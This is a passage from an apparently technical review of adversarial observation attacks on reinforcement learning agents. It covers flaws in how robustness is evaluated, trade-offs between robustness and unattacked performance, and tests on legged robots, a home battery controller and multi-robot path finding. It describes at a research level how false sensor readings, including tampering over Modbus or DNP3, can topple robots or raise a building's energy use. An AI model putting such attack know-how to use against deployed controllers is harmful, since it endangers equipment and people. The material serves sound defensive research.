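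No method did well on Hopper. The best worst-case return in this test was 1,487, and importance sampling reached only 1,569 against the same attackers. There is little sign of progress on this robot, since PA-ATLA had already kept a return of 1,529 in 2021, though against far fewer attackers. With a budget of 0.075, the attacker may be able to hide information that any policy would need to hop safely. The best achievable worst-case return is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better method could prevent.

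Andam and colleagues' choice of average also affects how safe the agents appear. They report the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the episodes. An agent that earns 4,500 in 80% of episodes and 200 in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 4,500 but an ordinary mean of 3,640. The RaC-Radial walker had an interquartile mean of 4,849 under Robust Sarsa, but its standard deviation was 2,002, which would fit an early fall in about a fifth of its episodes. For an agent that usually fails, the interquartile mean hides the successes. The walker that ended at 185 had a standard deviation of 1,907, so some of its episodes must have gone well.

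### Choosing which agent and which attacker to report

Training two agents with the same method can produce very different robustness, so results depend on which agent the researchers report. Suppose the worst-case returns of a method's agents follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 800. The median of 21 agents will be close to 2,000, while the best will average about 3,500. A paper that reports its best agent can appear to beat a paper that reports its median agent even if both used the same method.

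In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported results for median agents and chose the SA-PPO penalty weight by comparing the median agent for each candidate weight. So their results should be close to what another group would get from a typical training run.

Andam and colleagues instead reported their best agent. They selected agents with high natural returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, and ran the full test on the rest to find the one with the best return under attack. Choosing the best agent is reasonable for someone who wants to deploy one, but the return used to select it is likely to be an overestimate. Testing the agent against new attackers, trained after the selection, would give a fairer figure.

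Part of RaC-SA's lead may also come from having more settings to choose from. Andam and colleagues list four penalty weights and two entropy settings for ordinary smoothing, in addition to the learning rates. For RaC-SA, they list four learning rates for the multiplier, four upper limits on it and three tolerances. If they tried every combination, they tested six times as many settings for RaC-SA.

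Tuning the attackers raises a similar problem. For ATLA agents, Zhang and colleagues tried attackers with learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times those of the attacker used in training. For the other agents, they centred the range on the agent's own learning rates. If the most effective learning rates for the attacker lay outside the range for one agent and inside it for another, the first agent would look safer.

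A large grid is not always necessary. If 5% of the settings produce a dangerous attacker, 30 settings drawn at random will include at least one 79% of the time, and 90 will do so 99% of the time. But the search has to be repeated for each agent, because the most damaging settings differ between defences.

Searching many attackers for the strongest can also make an agent look slightly too weak. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 900. With 50 episodes per attacker, the lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 350 points below the true average by chance. Running the selected attacker again on new episodes removes this error. Andam and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per attacker, which makes the error much smaller.

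### How far published results can be compared

Returns from different papers often differ even for the same robot, method and budget. The undefended hopper earned about 3,167 without an attack in both of Zhang and colleagues' papers. Random noise with a budget of 0.075 reduced this to 2,915 in the 2020 paper and 2,101 in the 2021 paper. The walker trained with SA-PPO and convex relaxation earned 4,487 without an attack in both papers. Under Robust Sarsa, it earned 2,168 in the 2020 paper and 3,808 in the 2021 paper, although both used the same 30 attack settings. Chance variation over 50 episodes is too small to explain these gaps, so the agents or the details of the tests must have differed.

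Even results in the same table may come from different tests. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues listed Fischer and colleagues' student network next to SA-DQN. The student network scored 32.5 in Freeway under an attack with four PGD steps, while SA-DQN was tested with ten.

Mohan and colleagues blame such problems on custom code. Image classification has shared test suites such as RobustBench, but most reinforcement learning studies use their own attack settings, budgets and measures. The team's library, RoAd-RL, is a common framework for combining any agent with any attack and defence. Their benchmark runs each combination at five budgets, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed, or 115,200 episodes in all.

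A common framework makes tests repeatable, but not necessarily strong. RoAd-RL's benchmark covers FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack that changes only a few coordinates. It includes no learned attackers or adversarially trained agents, so it does not yet show whether SA-PPO or ATLA is robust. Its attacks also calculate the perturbation from the policy alone, before the defence processes it. For the SAC agent on the moon-landing task, averaging the last three observations raised the score under PGD from 59% to 75% of the clean return, but an attacker who knew about the averaging could bypass it with a steady perturbation.

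The benchmark's score averages over budgets from 0 to 0.05, so an agent can fail at the largest budget and still score fairly high. For example, an agent that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 would score 75%, close to the 79% that the DQN lander scored under FGSM. The PPO lander scored between 128% and 147% when attacked, but Mohan and colleagues do not count this as robustness because the agent had barely learned the task and small perturbations sometimes helped it.

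The same budget can also allow perturbations of different sizes. RoAd-RL limits the change to each coordinate for agents with discrete actions, such as DQN, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC. The lander observes eight numbers, so a budget of 0.05 allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.14 against the DQN agent but only 0.05 against the SAC agent. The SAC agent still lost more under PGD than the DQN agent did.

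### An evaluation that could settle the question

The most informative results so far come from running new attacks on previously trained agents, because only the attack changes. This requires researchers to publish their trained agents, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2020. For a good evaluation, researchers would collect such agents from every major method, with several training runs of each, and report the median and spread. They would select the agents before training the attackers for the final test.

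A stronger test would attack each agent with versions of Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD tuned to that agent, and with attackers that have memory of their earlier perturbations. All the attackers would have access to the whole defence, including any noise or filtering it applies to the observations. The results would include both the average return and the return in the worst tenth of episodes, because an average can hide occasional disasters.

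Two checks would reveal weak attackers. One is to keep raising the attacker's perturbation budget. Once the attacker can hide the true state completely, an agent that needs its observations must fail, so a return that stays high suggests that the attack is broken or that the task hardly requires observation. The other is to run the same attackers in small environments, such as grid worlds, where a policy's exact worst-case value is known. If an attacker comes nowhere near that value, there is little reason to trust it for testing a robot.

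Even then, the question is settled for a given agent only when a certificate guarantees as much reward as the agent earns under the strongest attack. This has happened in some Atari games at small perturbation budgets, but not for the Hopper at a budget of 0.075.

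## Must a robust policy perform worse when nobody attacks?

Robust training has lowered natural return in some environments and raised it in others. SA-PPO's smoothness penalty cut natural return from 7,117 to 3,632 on HalfCheetah, but the same kind of penalty raised it from 5,271 to 6,624 on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues report noticeable gains in natural return in several environments.

The rise on Humanoid only shows that ordinary PPO had not reached the best possible natural return. The fall on HalfCheetah is harder to interpret. Withstanding attacks may require running more slowly, or the training may have gone badly. The drop was much smaller in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, where Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained 17 agents of each kind. The median SA-PPO agent earned 4,780 and the median ordinary PPO agent 5,048. But the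 SA-PPO agent's worst return under attack was 1,443, compared with 2,512 for the older, slower agent. A lighter penalty in the newer training could explain both the smaller drop and the weaker robustness.

The true loss from robustness is the best natural return of any policy minus the natural return of the policy with the highest worst-case value. When nobody attacks, this robust policy earns at least its worst-case value, provided the attacker is allowed to leave observations unchanged. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the best natural return and the best worst-case value. In the short version of Freeway that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved, where both the policy and the attacker had memory, these were 0.857 and 0.817, so robustness lowers the natural return by at most 5%. Nobody knows either number for the simulated robots.

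### When similar observations call for different actions

In the lamp example, robustness does conflict with performance when nobody attacks. An agent that presses the observed side with probability q earns 10q without an attack and, if q is at least 0.5, 10(1 − q) under the optimal attack. Whatever the training method, each point of natural return above 5 lowers attacked return by one point.

Most tasks are less extreme. Suppose a robot on a 10-metre line should turn left before the 5-metre mark and right after it, and an attacker can shift its position reading by 0.1 metres. The attacker can cause a wrong turn only within 0.1 metres of the mark, a stretch that covers 2% of the line. A wrong turn there does little harm if both turns are about equally good near the mark, but it may be catastrophic if the mark is the edge of a staircase.

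Let Q*(s, a) be the action-value under the best ordinary policy, and suppose that moving the state by ε changes it by at most Lε for every action. If a is the best action in the true state s and b the best action at the observation ŝ, then

Q*(s, b) ≥ Q*(ŝ, b) − Lε ≥ Q*(ŝ, a) − Lε ≥ Q*(s, a) − 2Lε

A wrong action therefore reduces the return by at most 2Lε, and attacks throughout an episode reduce it by at most 2Lε/(1 − γ). With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the best ordinary policy loses at most 2 points, so robustness and performance without attacks can conflict strongly only if values change steeply over small distances. This is more likely in Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, than in HalfCheetah, where the episode continues after a stumble.

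### If perturbations never change the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that the conflict disappears in most practical tasks. They assume that every observation in B(s) has the same best action as s. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, build this condition into the model. In their intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), the attacker may choose only from

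B*(s) = the observations in B(s) whose best action under Q* is the same as that of s

The best ordinary policy then takes an optimal action in every state, whatever the attacker shows it. An attack therefore doesn't reduce its reward, and no policy can earn more even without an attack, so it is optimal in both settings.

The lamp example violates the assumption because the best action is left in state L and right in state R. B*(L) therefore contains only L, and B*(R) contains only R. This means the ISA-MDP for this example allows no attacks, and its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who swaps the observations of L and R.

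Li and colleagues use a theorem to argue that such exceptions are rare. Under the theorem, every exception lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best, or of a state where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They estimate that the exceptions take up a share of the state space on the order of ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Ties usually form a boundary between regions where different actions are best, whereas this estimate assumes they are isolated points. Suppose the states fill a cube with the hopper's 11 coordinates, each running from 0 to 1, and the budget is 0.075. The states within the budget of a single point fill less than a billionth of the cube, while those within the budget of a flat boundary across one coordinate fill 15%.

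In a continuous state space without gaps, the 2024 assumption can hold everywhere only if one action is best in every state. This is because any state can be reached from any other in steps smaller than ε, and under the assumption no such step changes the best action. The assumption is plausible for Atari at a budget of 1/255 because real frames are further apart than that. It fits the simulated robots poorly. The theory covers a finite list of actions, but a robot's best torque normally shifts a little with every change in posture, so B*(s) may contain little besides s.

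### Why an optimal target can still give a fragile network

Ordinary DQN training produces Atari agents that lose every point under attack, even though it should approach a robust policy if the best ordinary policy is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to DQN's use of the average Bellman error, where the Bellman error is the difference between Q(s, a) and its training target. A network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong in narrow regions between states it gets right.

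Suppose states run from 0 to 1 and the network picks the wrong action in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide. It errs in 1% of states, which hardly affects its return when nobody attacks. But every state is within 0.005 of such an interval, so an attacker who can shift observations by that much can cause a mistake in any state.

Limiting the largest error in the Q-values, called the infinity norm, prevents the network from misranking the best action wherever that action leads by a clear margin. If every Q-value is within 0.1 of the true one, the network cannot misrank two actions whose true values differ by more than 0.2. Li and colleagues prove that for some environments, a small error in any other p-norm, such as the average or the root mean square, still allows adversarial perturbations near almost every state. With a small infinity-norm error, the only vulnerable states in their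 example lie in a band about 2ε wide. Even a perfect network has this band, because it surrounds the point where the best action changes and their assumption fails.

Q* is unknown, so training has to work with the Bellman error. By the usual contraction argument, a largest Bellman error of e keeps every Q-value within e/(1 − γ) of Q*. Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), therefore looks for the worst error within B(s) for each stored transition:

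error = max over ŝ in B(s) of | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

Strictly, the target should be the one for ŝ, but the game was never in ŝ, so the method uses the target for s instead. In a smooth environment, this adds an error at most proportional to ε. CAR-DQN then weights each transition in a batch in proportion to exp(error/λ). If λ = 1 and two transitions have errors of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight.

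Unlike SA-DQN and RADIAL, CAR-DQN has no separate penalty that could make the network's Q-values less accurate. The table gives natural returns, then returns under ten-step PGD at 1/255. The robust agents used convex relaxation or interval bounds.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL | WocaR | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 |
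| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 1,350 / 1,348 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 / 0 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 43,686 / 45,636 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

In Pong, every agent scored 21 without an attack, and all the robust ones still scored 21 under attack. In these games, agents can be made robust at this budget with little or no loss of natural return. Some of the gains over ordinary DQN may come from longer training, because the robust agents trained for 4.5 million steps on top of the ordinary network's 6 million.

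Li and colleagues also defend their assumption with training curves in which CAR-DQN's natural and attacked returns almost coincide. The curves show that one network can do well in both settings. They cannot show that the worst-case value is equally high, because PGD chooses each perturbation without accounting for later steps. RADIAL also lost almost nothing, although its theory doesn't use the infinity norm.

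An ablation casts more doubt on the infinity norm as the explanation. Training on the ordinary average or root-mean-square Bellman error gave agents that scored 0 under attack in Road Runner, while CAR-DQN kept 48,230. Unlike those agents, CAR-DQN searches over B(s) and gives the worst transitions extra weight. When Li and colleagues kept the search but weighted all transitions equally, the agent still scored 36,760 under attack in Road Runner and 1,316 in BankHeist, so the search provides most of the robustness. Training only on the worst transition in each batch lowered natural return in Road Runner from 49,500 to 25,160.

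### Training that stalls at a poor policy

The loss of natural return is far larger for the robots. Li, Lv and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the two earlier papers, compared ordinary PPO with a version that maximises the return under the strongest attacker, which they call adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). ARPO's natural return was lower than PPO's by 32% in Hopper, 55% in Walker2d, 72% in HalfCheetah and 68% in Ant. (The paper prints 56% for Walker2d, but its returns give 55%.) But the lowest return under attack in Ant rose from −3,107 with PPO to 1,648 with ARPO.

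They argue that the two kinds of training have the same optimum but that ARPO stops before reaching it. Gradient methods stop at a stationary policy, one that no small change improves. Under the strongest attacker, the worst-case value drops sharply wherever the policy is fragile, and these drops form valleys that separate poor policies from good ones.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has two states and two actions. The attacker may show the policy either state, but action 1 is best in both, so the example is an ISA-MDP. The value averaged over the two starting states is 1.03 for always taking action 1, −0.65 for always taking action 2, and −2.09 for the worst policy, which takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

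Suppose training starts from the policy that always takes action 2. Without an attacker, training improves this policy by first learning to take action 1 in state 2, which raises the value immediately. Under attack, the same step moves the agent towards the worst policy, because the attacker swaps the observations and the agent sometimes takes action 1 in state 1 but never in state 2. The agent could avoid this by shifting to action 1 equally in both states, but the value would fall from −0.65 to about −0.94 before rising to 1.03, so a gradient method does not make that shift. In a simple example of this kind, about a third of starting policies ended at the poor solution.

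The same thing may not happen on robots, since the example has only two parameters, while a policy network has thousands. But one result suggests that ARPO could have earned more reward there. The critic attack changes only the policy's observations, yet it raised the ARPO hopper's return from 2,101 to 3,156.

The experiments also use a weaker attacker than the theory does. ARPO's training program searches one state at a time for the observation that most reduces PPO's clipped objective for the action taken, without planning over the episode as the optimal attacker would.

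### BARPO weakens the attacker

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, bilevel ARPO (BARPO), separates the attacker's goal from the agent's. The lower level chooses the perturbation, and the upper level trains the policy to earn as much as possible under it. An attacker that always reports the truth gives ordinary training, and one that minimises the return gives ARPO. BARPO's attacker lies in between:

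ν(s) = the ŝ in B(s) that maximises KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) )

This is the maximal action difference attack. It cannot do more damage than the optimal attacker, so the valleys are shallower. Its strength follows from its goal, whereas Schott and colleagues' method estimates a suitable attack size for each state.

SA-PPO penalises the change in the policy's action probabilities caused by the perturbed observation ŝ, while BARPO trains the policy to make good actions likely at ŝ. BARPO also includes the ordinary PPO objective, and a weight κ sets the importance of the objective computed at ŝ. The agent gathers its experience on clean observations.

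The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 agents.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ARPO | ARPO with ordinary objective | BARPO alone | BARPO with ordinary objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
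| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO was the only method that beat ARPO in both settings on every robot, though only slightly under attack on Hopper. ARPO therefore did not have to lose natural return to be robust. The column for ARPO with the ordinary objective added also supports this, and there the attacker is unchanged. On HalfCheetah, adding that objective raised the natural return from 1,412 to 4,997 and left the attacked return where it was. The attacked return fell only on Ant.

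ARPO fails most clearly on Humanoid, where it earned 551 without an attack, compared with 5,227 for PPO and 6,615 for full BARPO. It still earned 522 under the worst of four attacks, so this nearly useless policy scores very well on what the paper calls robustness, the share of natural return lost.

BARPO still involves some trade-off between natural and attacked returns. On HalfCheetah, raising κ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the natural return from 5,133 to 4,837 and raised the attacked return from 749 to 3,181. Raising it further to 1 lowered the natural return by another 994 points and raised the attacked return by only 255. The pattern was similar on Ant, where the same three weights gave natural returns of 5,596, 5,557 and 5,024 and attacked returns of 439, 1,413 and 2,825. On Hopper, however, κ = 0.3 gave the highest return both with and without attacks.

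The loss of unattacked performance on HalfCheetah at the highest weight is probably avoidable. Andam and colleagues' RaC-SA agent scored over 4,800 there both with and without an attack, at the same budget, and one agent is enough to show that such a policy exists. It does not show that a robust policy can match the best ordinary ones when nobody attacks, because ordinary agents have reached 7,117, and their faster gait may depend on accurate observations.

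The trade-off between robustness and normal performance looks more real in Hopper. In Andam and colleagues' tests, the two agents that scored about 1,500 under attack scored about 2,600 without one, over 900 less than the agent with plain smoothing. BARPO's agent seems to avoid this trade-off, scoring 3,684 without an attack and 1,340 under attack, but it was tested against far fewer attackers.

### Experiments that could tell the two apart

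The most direct test would measure how often similar states need different actions. A simulator can start from any state, so researchers could take a state s that a good agent visits, pick another state ŝ within the perturbation budget of s, and find the best action for each. They would then take the best action for ŝ while in s and record how much return is lost. If the loss is small everywhere, a large drop in natural return must come from training. If the loss is large in states the agent cannot avoid, robustness probably does conflict with natural return, at least for agents without memory.

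A second test would change only the starting point, continuing ARPO training from the BARPO walker that earns 4,287 without an attack and 3,473 under attack. If both returns hold steady, ARPO's usual result of 2,095 comes from failing to reach good policies. If the natural return falls while the attacked return rises, the two goals do compete. If both fall, the problem lies in the attacker or the learning algorithm. Researchers would have to measure the attacked returns with newly trained attackers, since those trained against the original walker may miss weaknesses in the new one.

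Researchers could check both tests in small environments, where exact solvers can find the best natural and worst-case values. In one version of a task, the best action would be the same throughout every B(s). In another, it would change within some of these sets. Any natural return that a method loses in the first version is a training failure, and the difference between its results in the two versions shows how well it handles a conflict of known size.

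For the full-size robots, researchers could repeat the sweep over κ with longer training and more agents, and plot the best attacked return found at each level of natural return. If the tradeoff comes from a training failure, it should shrink as the search improves. If the curve stops improving across several methods and strong attackers, a real conflict between natural and attacked return becomes the better explanation, although proving it would require an upper bound on what any policy can achieve.

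## Do norm-bounded observation attacks matter for deployed systems?

A defence that lowers the natural return is worth having only if the observation errors it guards against actually occur. Nobody has much reason to falsify what an Atari agent or a simulated hopper observes, but whether such errors occur matters in practice for a walking robot or a power-grid controller.

Deployed systems never observe their true state exactly. A walking robot estimates its tilt from noisy motion sensors, and a reflection or a fake signal can make a car's GPS position wrong. Engineers seldom know the exact distribution of these errors, but they may know how large the errors get. If a tilt estimate is never wrong by more than 3 degrees, a policy that provably copes with every error up to 3 degrees will cope with the real ones. This is a reason to study bounded attacks even if nobody wants to harm the system.

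Attacks can also reveal weaknesses that random testing misses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a simulated four-legged robot through four standard tests with random pushes, and it never fell in 1,000 trials. A learned attacker with the same limit on force made it fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it by joystick, using pushes and steering commands, and only three succeeded.

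False observations show the same gap between random and chosen disturbances. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Random noise lowered the reward per step by just over 1%. With the same budgets, their attack, STAR, which learns which readings to alter most, lowered it by 34% on Aliengo and 37% on ANYmal. After further training against STAR, the median reward stayed above 0.83 on Aliengo and 1.0 on ANYmal under all the attacks tested, compared with 0.94 and 1.14 for the original policies without an attack.

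The published fall rates imply that ANYmal fell about once every 40 seconds without an attack and once every 1.3 seconds under STAR. Aliengo fell about every two seconds even without an attack, so its controller was far from ready for use. STAR also requires access to the policy's weights and can alter every reading, including joint angles, which real robots measure very accurately.

### Easier ways to cause a failure

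The main objection is that a real attacker would rarely choose this kind of attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no compelling example. Researchers often motivate their work with a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly to fool a self-driving car. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car must handle a missing sign even without an attacker.

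The objection is stronger for an attacker who can alter every reading at every step. Such an attacker could replace the readings altogether, and the only obvious reason to keep each change small is to avoid detection. But a norm is a poor measure of what an observer would notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible but is usually a large change under any of the standard norms.

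They also describe an attacker who alters nothing and waits for the system to make a mistake. Training that makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary images helps this attacker, as does training that makes a controller perform worse when nobody interferes with it.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored the paper and had helped introduce FGSM, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how many errors there are. He also considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

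The paper's objections concern classifiers and apply only partly to controllers. Someone needs a motive to knock over a sign, but a robot's tilt estimate can drift without an attacker. A controller also acts many times a second, so small errors can add up to a fall. Researchers can test on a robot whether realistic errors do this.

### Three degrees of tilt on a real robot

Shi and colleagues attacked a controller that had guided an ANYmal robot in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. They based the attacker's limits on experience with robots in the field. The attacker could not change the joint sensor readings, because those sensors have negligible errors. It could shift the estimated roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3 degrees each. The researchers had found using motion capture that the robot's own estimate was wrong by almost 3 degrees at times, even on a flat indoor floor.

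The attacker could also send misleading commands of up to 0.5 metres per second. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so an error needed at least 0.4 seconds to swing from one extreme to the other. This limit resembles the one on temporally coupled attackers. The researchers also added a penalty that made the attack smoother still.

Misleading commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees made the robot lose its balance both in simulation and on real hardware, but it stayed upright in both when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness found in simulation is real. In simulation, none of orientation errors, misleading commands or small forces on the feet toppled the robot alone, but any two of them together did, so a test that allowed only false observations would have missed the danger.

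The attacker's goal also mattered. When Shi and colleagues trained the attacker on the negative of the robot's reward, as in the standard learned attack, it failed to make the robot fall. A fall gives a reward of 0, while walking badly brings penalties, so an attacker that minimises reward gains little by causing a fall. Rewarding the attacker for falls, shaking and excessive torques worked. A policy with a good worst-case return can therefore still be unsafe if its reward does not reflect the harm an accident would do.

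The researchers then continued training the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing a learned attacker instead of random disturbances. This attacker could also apply forces to the feet. After this training, newly trained attackers could not topple the robot with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, either in simulation or in the real world, even when an operator also pushed it. The added robustness barely affected performance, as the controller's speed-tracking error changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on four kinds of terrain.

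*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports a second hardware test, on a mobile robot. The attacker has no access to the policy's weights. It uses demonstrations to train an imitation of the policy and estimate its safety limits. It then searches for a false observation that would lead the imitation into an unsafe state, and feeds that observation to the real robot's policy. In the study's wider tests, a smoothness regulariser made these attacks less damaging to safety, while adversarial training protected the controllers inconsistently.

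### A home battery with false readings

Someone on the local network can alter sensor readings in transit when energy equipment uses the common Modbus or DNP3 protocols. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) point out that this takes less access than seizing the controller. They used real weather and electricity measurements from California to simulate a building whose agent decides when to charge and discharge a battery.

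A PPO agent with 20 fixed charging levels reduced electricity consumption to 88% of what the building used without a learned controller. Simple gradient attacks changed about 99% of its actions, yet consumption rose only to 91% or 93%, because most of the new actions were nearly as good. An attack that steered the agent towards the worst action at each step raised consumption to 327%, but it changed temperature readings by several degrees every hour, which an operator could easily notice.

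The researchers' own attack is designed to make the agent charge when it should discharge, and vice versa. They also built a stealthier version that changed most readings by at most 3% of their range and did not change the clock or solar output. It raised consumption by 8.5 percentage points for a SAC agent and 10.4 points for a PPO agent with continuous actions, but only 2.5 points for the agent limited to fixed action levels. Fixed levels served as a defence without making the agent perform worse when there was no attack.

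A statistical test could not distinguish the stealthy false readings from the true ones. It could distinguish them when applied to the changes from one hour to the next, because the attack made readings jump more than usual. However, the test used the true readings for comparison, and a real operator would have only historical data.

The study shows why a defence can succeed against the attack it was trained on and still be a poor choice. ATLA, which trains the agent and a learned attacker in turn, nearly eliminated the effect of that attacker and reduced the damage from gradient attacks. But the ATLA agent consumed more electricity in normal operation, so it still used more than the ordinary agent under simple gradient attacks. Under attack, it did better than the ordinary agent on daily peaks and sudden changes in demand.

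The large perturbations used in ATLA's training may explain part of this loss. The training attacker could shift the temperature by 16% of its range and the electricity price by 52%, far more than in the stealthy attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not generally recommend ATLA against attackers who know the agent's weights. They consider it more promising for large storage facilities, whose consumption could affect the whole grid. Their simulation covers one building, and causing a blackout would require attacks on many buildings or on one very large consumer.

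### When the attack depends on the input format

Some agents fail under perturbations that a simple filter would remove. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot observes the cells around it as 75 numbers, each 0 or 1, that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal. The share of robots that reached their goals fell from 95.8% without an attack to 2.5% in the worst of 21 test settings, which Ahmed identifies as a one-step attack with a budget of 0.20.

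Adversarial training with a smoothness regulariser raised the worst result from 2.5% to 59.2%, and adding a penalty based on randomised smoothing raised it to 77.5%. The final agents still reached 95.0% of their goals without an attack. However, a ten-step attack with the same budget and five random starts left the undefended agents at 72.5% and the best defended ones at 82.5%. A longer search should not do so much less damage to the undefended agents, so the rise from 2.5% to 77.5% probably exaggerates the benefit against other attacks.

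Rounding each input to the nearest whole number would undo any perturbation below 0.5. A real detector that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle would change one input from 0 to 1. This error far exceeds a budget of 0.20, and rounding would not remove it. The tests do include several kinds of random noise, and the average over all 21 settings rose from 73.3% to 94.8%.

There is no such simple fix for camera images. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that plan using world models, which learn to predict how the agent's surroundings will change. The agents performed 20 simulated tasks, such as pressing buttons with a robot arm and balancing a pole. JPEG compression and a filter that smooths out isolated pixels recovered part of the performance lost to the attacks, but less when the attacker took the filter into account.

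How often the attacker can interfere also matters a lot. The table gives the average score of one of these agents, Dreamer, on four tasks and over budgets from 0 to 0.12, where 1 is the maximum. The attack is designed to make the agent's observations contradict its world model's predictions.

| Frames altered | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.911 | 0.585 |
| Every second frame | 0.921 | 0.803 |
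| Every fourth frame | 0.966 | 0.950 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.966 | 0.963 |

The agent recovered almost completely when three true frames followed each false one. Other attacks in the benchmark were usually stronger than this one, but their effect also faded as true frames became more frequent. An attacker with an unreliable connection to the camera may therefore do little damage.

### The missing record of real attacks

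None of these studies reports an attack of this kind on a deployed reinforcement learning system. The attacks on physical robots were the researchers' own experiments.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen. An operator whose robot falls will probably suspect a faulty sensor first, and Broda-Milian and colleagues note that false observations can conceal the cause of an attack. If there had been 20 attacks, each with a 10% chance of being reported, there would still be a 12% chance of no reports. There would also be no reports if few systems worth attacking used such policies yet.

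Gilmer and colleagues cite real attacks on other machine learning systems. Spammers design images from scratch to get past filters, and people who illegally stream films crop them or film a screen. These attackers make large, obvious changes, which supports the view that attackers prefer simple methods. But they control the whole input, and someone who tampers with a robot's sensors may not.

### Facts that would settle the question for a given system

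Whether these attacks matter depends first on who can write to the sensor channel. If the readings travel over an open network, the operator should assume that an attacker can alter them and find out which ones and how often. If they travel over a short cable inside a locked machine, an attacker who reaches the cable can probably do worse things than alter readings, so only natural errors are left to defend against. The perturbation budget should then match each sensor's measured errors, as in the ANYmal tests.

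The operator also needs to know what happens to a reading before it reaches the policy. Rounding removes small changes to inputs that can only be 0 or 1, and a check for sudden jumps detects some attacks. The ANYmal attack altered the orientation estimate directly, but an attacker who could disturb only the motion sensor would first have to get the error past the software that computes the estimate.

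Finally, the operator has to weigh the harm from a failure against the drawbacks of the defence. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust image classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation works for a policy. If a defence lowers performance by x when nobody attacks and raises it by y under attack, it is worth using when the share of episodes under attack exceeds x / (x + y). The table applies this formula to results for HalfCheetah and Walker2d under four attacks, and to Ahmed's agents.

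| Defence | Loss without an attack | Gain under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,485 | 3,172 | 52% |
| PA-ATLA, HalfCheetah | 828 | 4,500 | 16% |
| PA-ATLA, Walker2d | 294 | 1,444 | 17% |
| Path finding, worst setting | 0.8 points | 75 points | 1% |
| Path finding, ten-step attack | 0.8 points | 10 points | 7% |

For a fall, these shares include only the lost reward. If an attack on the undefended HalfCheetah agent also caused damage worth 40,000 points, and PA-ATLA prevented that damage, the break-even share would drop from 16% to about 2%.
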